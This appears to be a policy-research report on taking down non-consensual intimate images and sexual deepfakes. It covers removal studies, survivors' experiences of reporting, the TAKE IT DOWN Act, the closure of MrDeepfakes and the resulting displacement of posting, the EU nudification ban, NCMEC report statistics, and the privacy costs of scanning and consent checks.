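Copyright notices got intimate images removed from X within a day, but they have worked much less well elsewhere. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked copyright notices about intimate images. They found the notices in Lumen, a Harvard database to which Google and other companies send the notices they receive. They searched for terms such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion" and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 1,564 notices involving 70,502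 web addresses. They sampled up to 50 addresses from each notice and checked daily whether the pages still worked and whether Google still listed them.

| | Website hosts | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gone within 48 hours | 4.0% | About a tenth |
| Median time to removal | More than 61 days | 11.7 days |
| Still there after 61 days | 52.7% | 0.04% |

Most of these notices concerned commercial material. Performers or their agents sent 1,514 of them, typically about copies of pictures they sell, and only 50 concerned private images.

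Lumen records notices sent to companies such as Google, and does not show whether or when the website hosting the images received one. Some victims write to both at once, while others turn to Google only after the website has refused. If a website removed a page immediately, the victim may never have sent Google a notice. The sample therefore probably overrepresents uncooperative websites, and the 4% is not the share of hosts that comply with a notice within 48 hours.

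Even so, about half of the pages were still online two months after being reported to a company that shares its notices with Lumen. In a longer series of notices, from 2012 to 2024, the websites named most often in complaints about private images were small. Many websites operate outside the United States, where an American copyright notice has little force. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to small platforms as well as large ones, but the FTC will also have difficulty collecting penalties from anonymous operators abroad.

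Removal from search results is the fallback in such cases. The page stays online, but people who search for the victim's name are less likely to find it. Google eventually delisted nearly every address in the sample, but the median time was 11.7 days, much longer than 48 hours. The Act may not shorten this delay, because it is aimed at forums for user-generated content. A search engine does not clearly fit that description, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, received one of the FTC's letters.

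### What reporting was like for thirteen survivors

An experiment with invented women can measure how a platform responds, but not how reporting affects the person who does it. Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025, months before platforms had to comply with the Act. The participants had dealt with large platforms such as Instagram, Discord and Reddit, and many with pornographic websites too. Some incidents dated back more than ten years.

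Three participants could stop reporting within a day. Seven needed months or years, two were still reporting when the interviews took place, and one gave no duration. The end of reporting didn't always mean that the last picture had disappeared, because some people deliberately avoided looking for new copies.

The reporting forms often didn't fit what had happened. One participant's abuser had stolen erotic photographs, set up an Instagram account in the participant's name and used a private website to solicit sex from their followers. Instagram's form accepted only one category, so the participant searched online for advice on whether impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content was most likely to get a response. They then reported the account every day and asked 10 to 15 friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled it for three days.

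Some people had unknowingly made reporting impossible by protecting themselves. One woman had repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her pictures, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, she had deleted messages she couldn't bear to see again, which also deleted the evidence. When she reported another user for offering to pay her for sexual images while she was a minor, the server's moderators banned her for several days.

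Reporting also meant looking at the pictures again. One participant no longer had copies of the photographs someone had stolen from Snapchat, so they had to find them on abusive websites and take screenshots to send to Google. They worried that a hacker could steal those screenshots too. Others waited while their images spread. Tumblr left one woman's picture online for two weeks. She said "there was no coming back from that," because other people had downloaded and shared it so often before Tumblr acted.

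Li and colleagues describe these experiences as institutional betrayal, a term from psychology for the further harm an institution causes when it fails someone who depends on it. The idea separates the harm a platform could prevent by redesigning its forms from the harm the abuser has already done. For example, a platform could hide a picture during review or let people choose several categories.

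The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited some participants through a victims' organisation and survivors' social media accounts, which may have attracted more people with long and difficult cases. But everyone in the sample had at least started a report, so people who gave up before finding the form are missing. In a study by the campaign group SVPA, every survivor who had formally reported abuse considered the experience overwhelmingly negative, but that sample may have similar biases.

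In June 2026, after enforcement of the Act had begun, Harlan and Jo (2026) still described platforms' reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome in *Mapping the Burden*. Their white paper appeared about two weeks after the deadline, too early to judge what the law had changed.

### Fast removal and reduced harm

Researchers and companies usually measure how quickly an image comes down or how many images a platform has processed, but neither figure measures harm. In the experiment on X, the copyright route was much faster, yet the pictures X removed had averaged 7.4 views and those it left online 9.1. The pictures came from new accounts with few followers, which attract almost no audience, and the researchers filed the copyright reports more than two weeks after posting. The same speed could have made a great difference for a picture spreading through a school.

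The victim of the Snapchat theft had the opposite problem. Many removals succeeded but brought little relief. The victim filled in Google's form four to six times, about every 48 to 72 hours, because the websites kept re-uploading the pictures. Sometimes a picture disappeared for only 24 hours. If that happened in every cycle, the picture was visible half to two-thirds of the time, yet Google could have counted each delisting as a success.

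| Record | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FTC letters and complaints | Activity by the regulator and by victims | Whether the images came down |
| Number of removals | Work by the platform | Images that nobody reported, and repeated uploads |
| Time from report to removal | The platform's speed | How long the image was up before the report, and who saw it |
| Number of hashes submitted | Use of a service such as StopNCII | Whether anyone ever tried to post the picture |
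| Number of hash matches | Copies that a platform recognised | New variants, and copies on other sites |
| Search delistings | Lower visibility in one search engine | The page itself |

Counts of hash matches come closest to measuring prevention. If a platform checks uploads before publication, each correct match blocks an attempt to post a known image. But one user who tries the same file 50 times would produce 50 matches, and a low count could mean either that abusers have given up or that they are making new variants the system doesn't recognise.

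Response times can also make a platform look better than it is. Truong and colleagues found that the delay from posting to removal was much longer than the response times platforms report, and that delay matters more to the victim.

A more useful record would follow individual images. For each one, a platform could publish when it first appeared, when someone reported it, when it was removed, how many people had seen it by each point and how often it reappeared. Platforms already have most of this information. The Applied Social Media Lab criticises the transparency reports they publish instead, and says they tell survivors too little about the progress of the reports survivors file.

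### Images outside the system, and firms that sell help

*Did They Consent to That?* (2024), an interview study of Europeans who share intimate images, points out that some victims never report an image because they don't know it exists. Surveys can't count these victims, who would answer that it has never happened to them. The problem is probably worse for synthetic images. Someone who has never taken a nude photograph has little reason to search for one, and a fake may circulate only in a private chat she isn't part of.

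Victims who do know about the images may have to keep searching for them for years, and some pay others to do it. Interviewees who could afford lawyers found that platforms became far more responsive. Even with a lawyer, one woman needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who had been sending pictures of her to people she knew.

The demand for help also attracts dishonest firms. In October 2026, the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which operates a service for victims of sextortion (threats to release someone's intimate images). The agency accuses the firm of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court has temporarily halted its activities. The case concerns deceptive advertising, so it does not test the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

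In South Korea, some companies offered to delete intimate videos from file-sharing sites for a fee, and others sold the sites filtering services. According to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a police investigation in 2018 found that many of these companies had secret links to the file-sharing sites, and often the same people owned both. People who owned both earned money when users downloaded a video and again when the victim paid to have it deleted, so they had little reason to make any removal permanent.

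## What followed new laws and the closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The closure took down everything on the site at once, whereas removal after a report takes down one image at a time. People who had posted there had to stop or go elsewhere. Two researchers used the coincidence of the two events to look for a change in how much people posted on other forums.

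### The closure

MrDeepfakes let people watch, post and commission sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) counted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site as of November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. According to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the site supposedly banned videos of private individuals, but hundreds of cases were documented.

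The House passed the Act on 28 April 2025. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes announced on its homepage that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, that data had been lost and that the site would not relaunch.

Nobody outside the site seems to know why the provider left. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not identify the company. The new law may have worried the provider, but there was also press pressure, since Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the person behind the site. If the law was the reason, it helped close the largest site of its kind a year before any platform had a legal duty to remove anything.

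### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other places where people share or request synthetic intimate images. Two are websites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board. They counted weekly posts on all three from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. On the two websites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting. They could not do this on 4chan because its users are anonymous.

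Comparing posts before and after the vote would not be enough, because a forum may be growing or shrinking anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other subforums on the same site that tracked the deepfake subforum closely before the vote. The mix then stands in for what the deepfake subforum would have done if nothing had happened:

gap in a week = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in subforum 1 + w₂ × posts in subforum 2 + …)

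The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake subforum received 100 posts a week before the vote, while two ordinary pornography subforums received 80 and 130. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a weighted average of 100, matching the deepfake subforum. If the ordinary subforums later receive 90 and 120 posts, the same weights predict 102 for the deepfake subforum. If it actually receives 140, that is 38 more than predicted. The real method chooses weights that fit many weeks at once.

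A gap could also appear by chance, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a placebo test. They treated each of the other subforums as if it were the affected one, built a synthetic control for it and measured how much worse the fit became after the vote. If the fit worsened most for the deepfake subforum out of 27 subforums, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. The number of usable subforums therefore limits how small the p-value can be. 4chan had only ten usable boards, including the request board, so its p-value could not fall below 0.10 however large the change was.

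### More posts on all three sites

| Subforum | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
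| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the gaps add up to about 17,000 extra posts on Website A, or 23% of all posts in that subforum during the study. The equivalent share is about 15% for 4chan's request board and 5% for Website B's AI category.

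Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the 4chan result as significant because its p-value was the lowest possible, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 the result is only suggestive.

The results for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" on Website B are compatible with no change. The analysis leaves out contributor counts for both categories because no mix of other subforums fitted them well before the vote. Users on Website B choose their own tags with little guidance, so some may have stopped using "Celebrities" after the vote while posting the same kind of picture. The "AI-generated" tag covers pictures of invented women as well as real ones, so some of the 102.7 extra posts a week may not be abuse.

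Website A is a better measure of abuse because nearly every post in its subforum concerns a real person. The subforum allows only fakes of adults who meet certain criteria for being well known.

Researchers read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts on 4chan and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate images. Requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. The increase of 3,294 posts a week includes replies as well as requests. The board averaged about 12 posts per thread, so if threads stayed the same length, the increase would be about 280 new threads a week, roughly 240 of them requesting such images.

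### Other causes for the rise

On Website A, posting began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before either the vote or the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation with a cut-off of 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 contributors a week, but the fit before the cut-off improved greatly. The average squared error for posts was 79 times as large after the cut-off as before it with the April date, and 635 times as large with the March date.

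They present this as a check that the increase does not depend on the exact date. It also suggests that the rise began before the House voted. Users could have been anticipating the law, since the Senate had already passed the bill, or reacting to the British deadline. They could hardly have been reacting to the closure of MrDeepfakes, which nobody had announced yet.

An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site had been back for only three days when the House voted. Some of the later posts could therefore be requests that people had been unable to make during the outage. At its average rate, the request board would have missed about 16,000 posts in 11 days, while the estimated increase over 23 weeks is about 76,000, so a backlog could explain at most about a fifth of the increase. The outage could also have changed who used the site, and the request board may have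 recovered differently from the other boards.

Better AI tools could have caused all the significant increases, even if the laws had no effect. The synthetic control accounts for changes that affect a whole site, such as a seasonal rise in visitors. But because it consists of ordinary pornography, it would not reflect a new generator that made deepfakes easier and so increased posts in the deepfake subforum. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports signs of such growth elsewhere, with sexual requests making up a growing share of the paid requests on Civitai. Civitai also changed its content policy on 23 April 2025, five days before the vote, which could have led some of its users to move to forums.

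The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also have affected the comparison subforums, because it covers real intimate images too, and some of Website A's other subforums are for material from paid subscription accounts. If fear of the law reduced posting there, the synthetic control would be too low, and the gap between it and the deepfake subforum would look too large.

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study cannot separate their effects, which could have been in opposite directions. If the closure had added 1,000 posts a week to Website A and the law had deterred 263, the net increase would still be 737. The law may therefore have deterred some posts even though the total rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot isolate the two effects, although they sometimes write that the Act's passage "caused" or "increased" the posting.

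### Whether the abuse moved or grew

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret their results mainly as displacement, with activity moving between sites instead of shrinking. They did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, so this is an inference from timing.

Many of Website A's new contributors had probably never posted on MrDeepfakes. Han and colleagues counted 1,880 people who had posted media on MrDeepfakes, while Website A gained an extra 111.2 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks. The comparison is inexact because some people may be counted twice in Website A's total, and MrDeepfakes gained contributors after Han and colleagues' count. The contributors who had never posted on MrDeepfakes may have been viewers who began posting when it closed, or people with no connection to it.

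There is also little sign that posting fell overall. MrDeepfakes had received fewer than 200 posts a week on average, according to the same data, so the estimated increase on Website A was several times larger than the number lost when MrDeepfakes closed. The change in total abuse is unknown because nobody counted posts on every site, in private groups or on Telegram.

The closure may still have reduced viewing. Videos on MrDeepfakes had drawn an average of about five million views a week, but the study has no view counts for the other sites. A video that 35,000 people would have watched on a famous site might reach far fewer on a forum that is harder to find. That would help the woman in it, even if the number of posts rose.

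The study also ended too early to test removal after reports. Sharing these images became a federal crime when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites during their study, so they tested only the effects of a legal warning and the loss of one site.

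The way each site handles removal requests gives some idea of where a removal duty could work. Website B generally appears to comply with requests, and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it no longer accepts. Website A offers no way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, so removal may come too late to matter. The largest well-measured increase was on Website A, which a US regulator would find hardest to reach.

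### Earlier closures

In February 2018, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, the forum where the early face-swap videos circulated, and MrDeepfakes launched about a week later. Over the next several years, the site's collection grew far larger than most of the Reddit posters could have made. This is the clearest example of a closure whose effect did not last, but it doesn't show how many r/deepfakes users gave up. People who had come across the forum while browsing Reddit may not have looked for a replacement.

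The closest legal parallel comes from sex advertising. In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking, and two large advertising sites shut down within two weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, commercial sex advertisements and visits to sites outside US jurisdiction had risen significantly.

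The parallel is imperfect because people who sell sex need to advertise to earn money, while most people who post deepfakes on free forums could stop without losing income. That should make deepfake posting easier to discourage. In research on other online communities, some bans reduced activity on the site that imposed them, and others moved it to places with weaker moderation.

### Seizures under the new laws

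Prosecutors began to close deepfake sites in 2026, after the period that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. On 12 June, the US government announced that it had seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published sexual fakes of famous women, according to National Law Review's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS* (2026). Italian police had alerted the Americans. TechSpot reports that prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A federal judge had found probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to commit crimes under the Act, so the seizure relied on its criminal provisions, not its 48-hour removal rule.

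In September, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 more domains under a state law. The sites sold AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 real people, mostly public figures. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one victim's complaint and that nobody had been charged. One complaint thus led to the removal of images of more than a thousand people, far more than a platform would normally take down in response. But the district attorney acknowledged that many similar sites were still operating. On 7 October, federal prosecutors announced the seizure of another two websites for child sexual abuse material as well as non-consensual intimate images (U.S. Department of Justice, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026).

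Search results can remain after police seize a domain. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 26 members, Google still listed pages on domains that were offline, for example because police had seized them, so someone searching for one of these politicians can still learn that such images existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delist a whole domain as soon as authorities seize it.

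No one has published a before-and-after count of posts or visits for any of these seizures, so their effect on the amount of abuse is unknown.

### The first day of the EU ban

The EU's ban gave providers of nudification systems from July until 2 December 2026 to change or withdraw them.

Mantzarlis reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The leading sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. In a test with an AI-generated face, six sites showed a nude picture for free. At least two sent the uploaded photograph to a model they labelled Qwen, which is open-weight.

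The one site that had disappeared operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Its operator may have closed it because of the ban. That would fit the idea that EU law works best on firms inside the EU, but one site is weak evidence. Several news reports and political statements repeat the figure of nine out of ten, but they all rely on one analysis by Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. No later count had appeared by 5 December.

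A check on the first morning shows whether operators complied in advance, but it cannot show what enforcement will achieve. Enforcement had barely begun. A week earlier, three member states still lacked the legal basis for it, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). One was Austria, which had not named an authority 16 months after the deadline. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties, as Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

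The ban's effect may depend largely on whether authorities look for violations or wait for complaints. The European Commission has opened a complaint tool for systems that its AI Office supervises, and people can also complain to national authorities or go to court. In a letter before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce it without waiting for complaints. Victims who receive a fake image often don't know which website made it, so authorities that relied on complaints would miss many of the services responsible.

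### Data that would show an effect

Researchers could use the October traffic figures as a baseline for the EU ban, then compare monthly visits from the EU with those from countries without a similar ban. A fall only in the EU would suggest that the ban caused it, while a fall everywhere could come from bad publicity or a change in Google's ranking.

A comparison of visits from inside and outside the EU would have to allow for people who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. If EU visits fell by a third, the EU figures would drop by 2.1 million a month. If all those visitors had switched to VPNs, visits from the rest of the world would rise by less than 7%, which ordinary monthly changes could easily hide. Test uploads from inside and outside the EU would show whether a site had stopped serving Europeans.

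Researchers would also need to keep updating the list of sites and allow for earlier growth. Indicator's ten leading sites in October 2025 had about a quarter as many visits as its ten leading sites a year later, though the two lists may differ. If the trade was growing quickly before the ban, a year without growth afterwards could be a success.

To test the American removal duty, researchers could extend the counts on Website A and Website B beyond May 2026 and record how long each post stays online. Counting only new posts would miss the benefit, because images are removed only after they appear. If the duty works, abusive posts should disappear sooner than before on Website B and last about as long as before on Website A.

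Traffic and post counts do not show how many people are depicted. Shultz and colleagues' search offers a way to measure this for one group. It found eight members of the European Parliament, all women, in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Other researchers could repeat the search each year, adding new websites. However, politicians are much easier to search for than schoolgirls, and an equivalent search for private individuals would mean compiling a list of their names and looking for nude pictures of them.

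## Costs to privacy and lawful expression

A filter has to examine every request to find the abusive ones, so most of the people whose prompts and photographs it scans have done nothing wrong. Removal after a report affects far fewer people, but it requires victims to disclose more about themselves and can take down lawful pictures.

### Where a prompt and its photograph go

Suppose a mother uploads a photograph of her toddler in a paddling pool and asks a hosted generator to remove the garden hose. The operator's software may compare the upload with hashes of known CSAM and use classifiers to score the photograph, her request and the edited picture. If all the scores are low, an employee will probably never look at any of it, but the operator may still store copies.

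How long an AI company keeps users' prompts and images depends on its policy. OpenAI's developer documentation in 2025 gave 30 days as the normal limit for abuse-monitoring logs. Some business customers could ask the company to keep no logs, but OpenAI still kept any image that its classifier flagged as child sexual abuse material, so that a person could review it. Google kept Gemini conversations that its human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Courts can also override these limits. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the company had to keep saving new ones until September.

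Keeping records only briefly protects lawful users, but it also makes persistent abusers harder to catch, because account limits rely on records of earlier attempts. xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Such lawsuits need evidence linking a request to a person.

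Reporting rules are stricter for images of children. US companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. NCMEC's CyberTipline makes the reports available to police. The law does not require companies to search for CSAM, partly because a court could treat a company that searches on government orders as a government agent, and government agents normally need a warrant. Companies have no similar duty to report images of adults, so an operator that catches someone trying to turn a colleague's photo into a nude can refuse the request without telling anybody.

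According to OpenAI, a report can include information about the user and the child as well as the image. US courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a reported file that no company employee has viewed. In 2021, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Wilson* that police needed one to open email attachments that Google had reported based only on a hash match. The ruling gives companies a reason to have someone view files before reporting them. This should reduce false reports, but it also means a stranger may look at a mother's photograph of her child.

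Authorities receive information about OpenAI's users mainly through the company's own reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, compared with 794 government requests for user data. Of those requests, 146 were for content, nearly double the 75 received in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75.

### What AI companies report to NCMEC

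The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, few of the 2025 reports were about somebody making a new image.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | Over 12,000 |
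| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to make CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how the user used AI | Over 133,000 |

NCMEC says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM, a total that combines the third, fourth and fifth rows. About four-fifths of those reports did not include a prompt, so they may not show what the user wanted the software to do.

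*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explained in January 2026 that Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025, and that by the company's own account none of them concerned AI-generated material. Bloomberg had just uncovered this. Amazon had been comparing its training data with hashes of known CSAM. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for several different reasons. The figure misled people for months because news reports treated the total as a surge in AI-made images.

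Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned CSAM. Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned this only the week before, and that the reports had included neither the file nor its hash. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said that scanning training data cannot provide as much detail as a consumer product.

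A loose matching threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data, because losing a harmless picture to a false match does little damage and does not cast suspicion on any particular user. Applying the same threshold to customers' uploads could lead to police investigations of innocent people.

NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon's AI services, xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, because more than half of their 2025 reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. It says that Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026. Companies also often fail to say that an image is synthetic. Between 2023 and 2025, they labelled just over 11,000 reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Police therefore can't rely on a company's label to determine whether they are looking for a child in immediate danger.

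OpenAI made about 69% more reports in the first half of 2026 than the roughly 75,000 it made a year earlier. This could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and one user or image can also lead to several reports. xAI made more than 70,000 reports and suspended 50,000 accounts in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to its own court complaint, which also mentions 244 arrests. Neither company has published how many of its reports were mistaken, and the small number of arrests doesn't mean that most of xAI's were, since investigations take time and many suspects live abroad.

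The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that, of the 4,192 referrals NCMEC sent to Irish police in 2020, police confirmed 852 as CSAM and classed 471 as false positives. Those referrals came mostly from ordinary platforms, so AI companies' reports could be more or less accurate.

### A father's medical photographs

The best-known false positive involved online storage, not an image generator. Kashmir Hill reported it in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor used them to prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically backed up the pictures to Google.

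Two days later, Google disabled Mark's account. He lost his email, contacts, stored photographs and, because Google was also his mobile provider, his phone number. He explained the medical purpose in an appeal, which Google rejected without giving a detailed reason. The company had also reported him, and San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark by phone or email, because Google had cut off both. Mark obtained the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account.

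A classifier caused this error by flagging the photographs, which were new and so could not have been caught by hash matching. Human review did not correct it, because the picture did show a child's genitals and the reviewer did not know that a nurse had requested it. More reviewers might not have helped, because Google needed to consider the father's explanation and the police findings. A parent who sent the same photograph to a chatbot for medical advice could have the same problem.

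Hill found a similar case in Texas. The two cases show how much a wrong decision can harm a user when a company suspends every service connected to an account, but they are too few to establish an error rate.

### Recognising a face and checking consent

Checking an adult's consent may require an operator to collect information that a nudity detector doesn't need. Refusing all sexual edits to pictures of real people avoids this, but it also stops people from making such edits to pictures of themselves.

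The operator could make an exception for them by asking the user for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photograph. This can show that the user is probably the person depicted, but it doesn't help a photographer whose model has consented unless the model also goes through the check. OpenAI's Sora app launched in 2025 with a similar check for ordinary videos. Users recorded themselves, chose who could use their likeness and could later withdraw permission. OpenAI therefore had to hold recordings of their faces and voices.

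The reverse approach is a list of people who refuse to appear in synthetic images. The operator would have to store a numerical template of each listed person's face and compare every uploaded face with those templates. People who wanted protection would have to hand over biometric data, and the software would also scan the faces of people who never joined the list, including bystanders in other people's photographs.

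European data protection law makes both designs difficult. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of a face becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify the person. Article 9 forbids such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An operator may therefore need a woman's consent to analyse her face before it can find out whether she consented to the image. Unlike a user taking a selfie, a classmate in an uploaded yearbook portrait can't agree to the comparison. Lawmakers could create a specific legal basis for it, with limits on storage and reuse. The AI Act also bans facial-recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which rules out the simplest way of recognising private individuals.

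Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue for damages. If a generator checks every face uploaded in Illinois, people who have never used it could sue the company that runs it.

Collecting identity documents also creates a risk that they will be leaked or misused. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' official IDs from a contractor that handled age-related appeals. A nudification site's ID records would be even more dangerous, because they could link a person's legal name and face to nude pictures. Some of these sites hide who owns them, so users would have little idea who had their documents.

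### What victims disclose, and what a hash conceals

Reporting can also reduce a victim's privacy. A large platform may handle the signature and contact details in a TAKE IT DOWN request responsibly, but a victim might reasonably hesitate to give her name and address to the anonymous owner of a deepfake site. A representative can send the request for her, which may keep her contact details private if the platform accepts the representative's instead.

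Hashing an image on the victim's device spares them one of the worst disclosures, having to share the image itself. NCMEC's Take It Down service for under-18s received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

Errors are harder to detect when victims submit only hashes of their images. Before NCMEC adds an image to its main list of CSAM hashes, its analysts review the image at least three times. Services that receive only hashes can't review the images, so someone could submit the hash of a politician's official portrait or a company's advertisement. A platform can prevent wrongful removal by having a person check the first match, but then a reviewer sees the image the victim wanted to keep private. Hashes can also reveal something about a picture. In 2021, a software researcher trained a model to reconstruct blurry but recognisable pictures from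 PhotoDNA hashes, so services need to keep victims' hashes secure.

NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying images because possessing most of them would be a crime, and publishing the hashes would help abusers test whether altered copies escape detection. Users must therefore trust the organisations that maintain the list. An independent auditor with legal authority to view samples could check the list for mistakes or added political material.

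### Scanning encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. The company can still act on reports, because a recipient can forward the decrypted picture to the company. To find abuse without a report, software has to examine the picture on the phone before encryption or after decryption.

Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021. It would have compared photographs with known CSAM hashes on the user's device before they reached Apple's online storage, and Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers produced unrelated pictures that had the same hash under Apple's method. Critics also warned that a government could order Apple to search for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

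The 30-match threshold would have protected users against isolated mistakes, but it would also have made the system a poor way to find intimate-image abuse, in which someone may send a single picture. A lower threshold would have caught more such cases but exposed more innocent users to review.

The EU debate over scanning private messages concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), not intimate images of adults. EU rules normally protect the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exception from 2021 allowed companies to scan for CSAM voluntarily. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to scan. The European Parliament's November 2023 position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited scanning orders to cases with reasonable grounds for suspicion. In November 2025, the member states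 dropped mandatory scanning from their position and supported making the voluntary exception permanent. The temporary exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and at the start of that year the institutions were still negotiating an extension and the permanent law.

Supporters of scanning phones point out that abused children often can't report the abuse. This argument is weaker for intimate images of adults, because a scanner can't determine whether they consented. If it flagged every nude picture, it would probably expose mostly couples who had exchanged pictures willingly.

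### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's 2026 law applies whether or not the person shown consented, so companies don't need to check for consent. It bars website and app owners from letting users alter or generate a picture to show an identifiable person's "intimate part" that wasn't visible in the original, if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts too much lawful speech.

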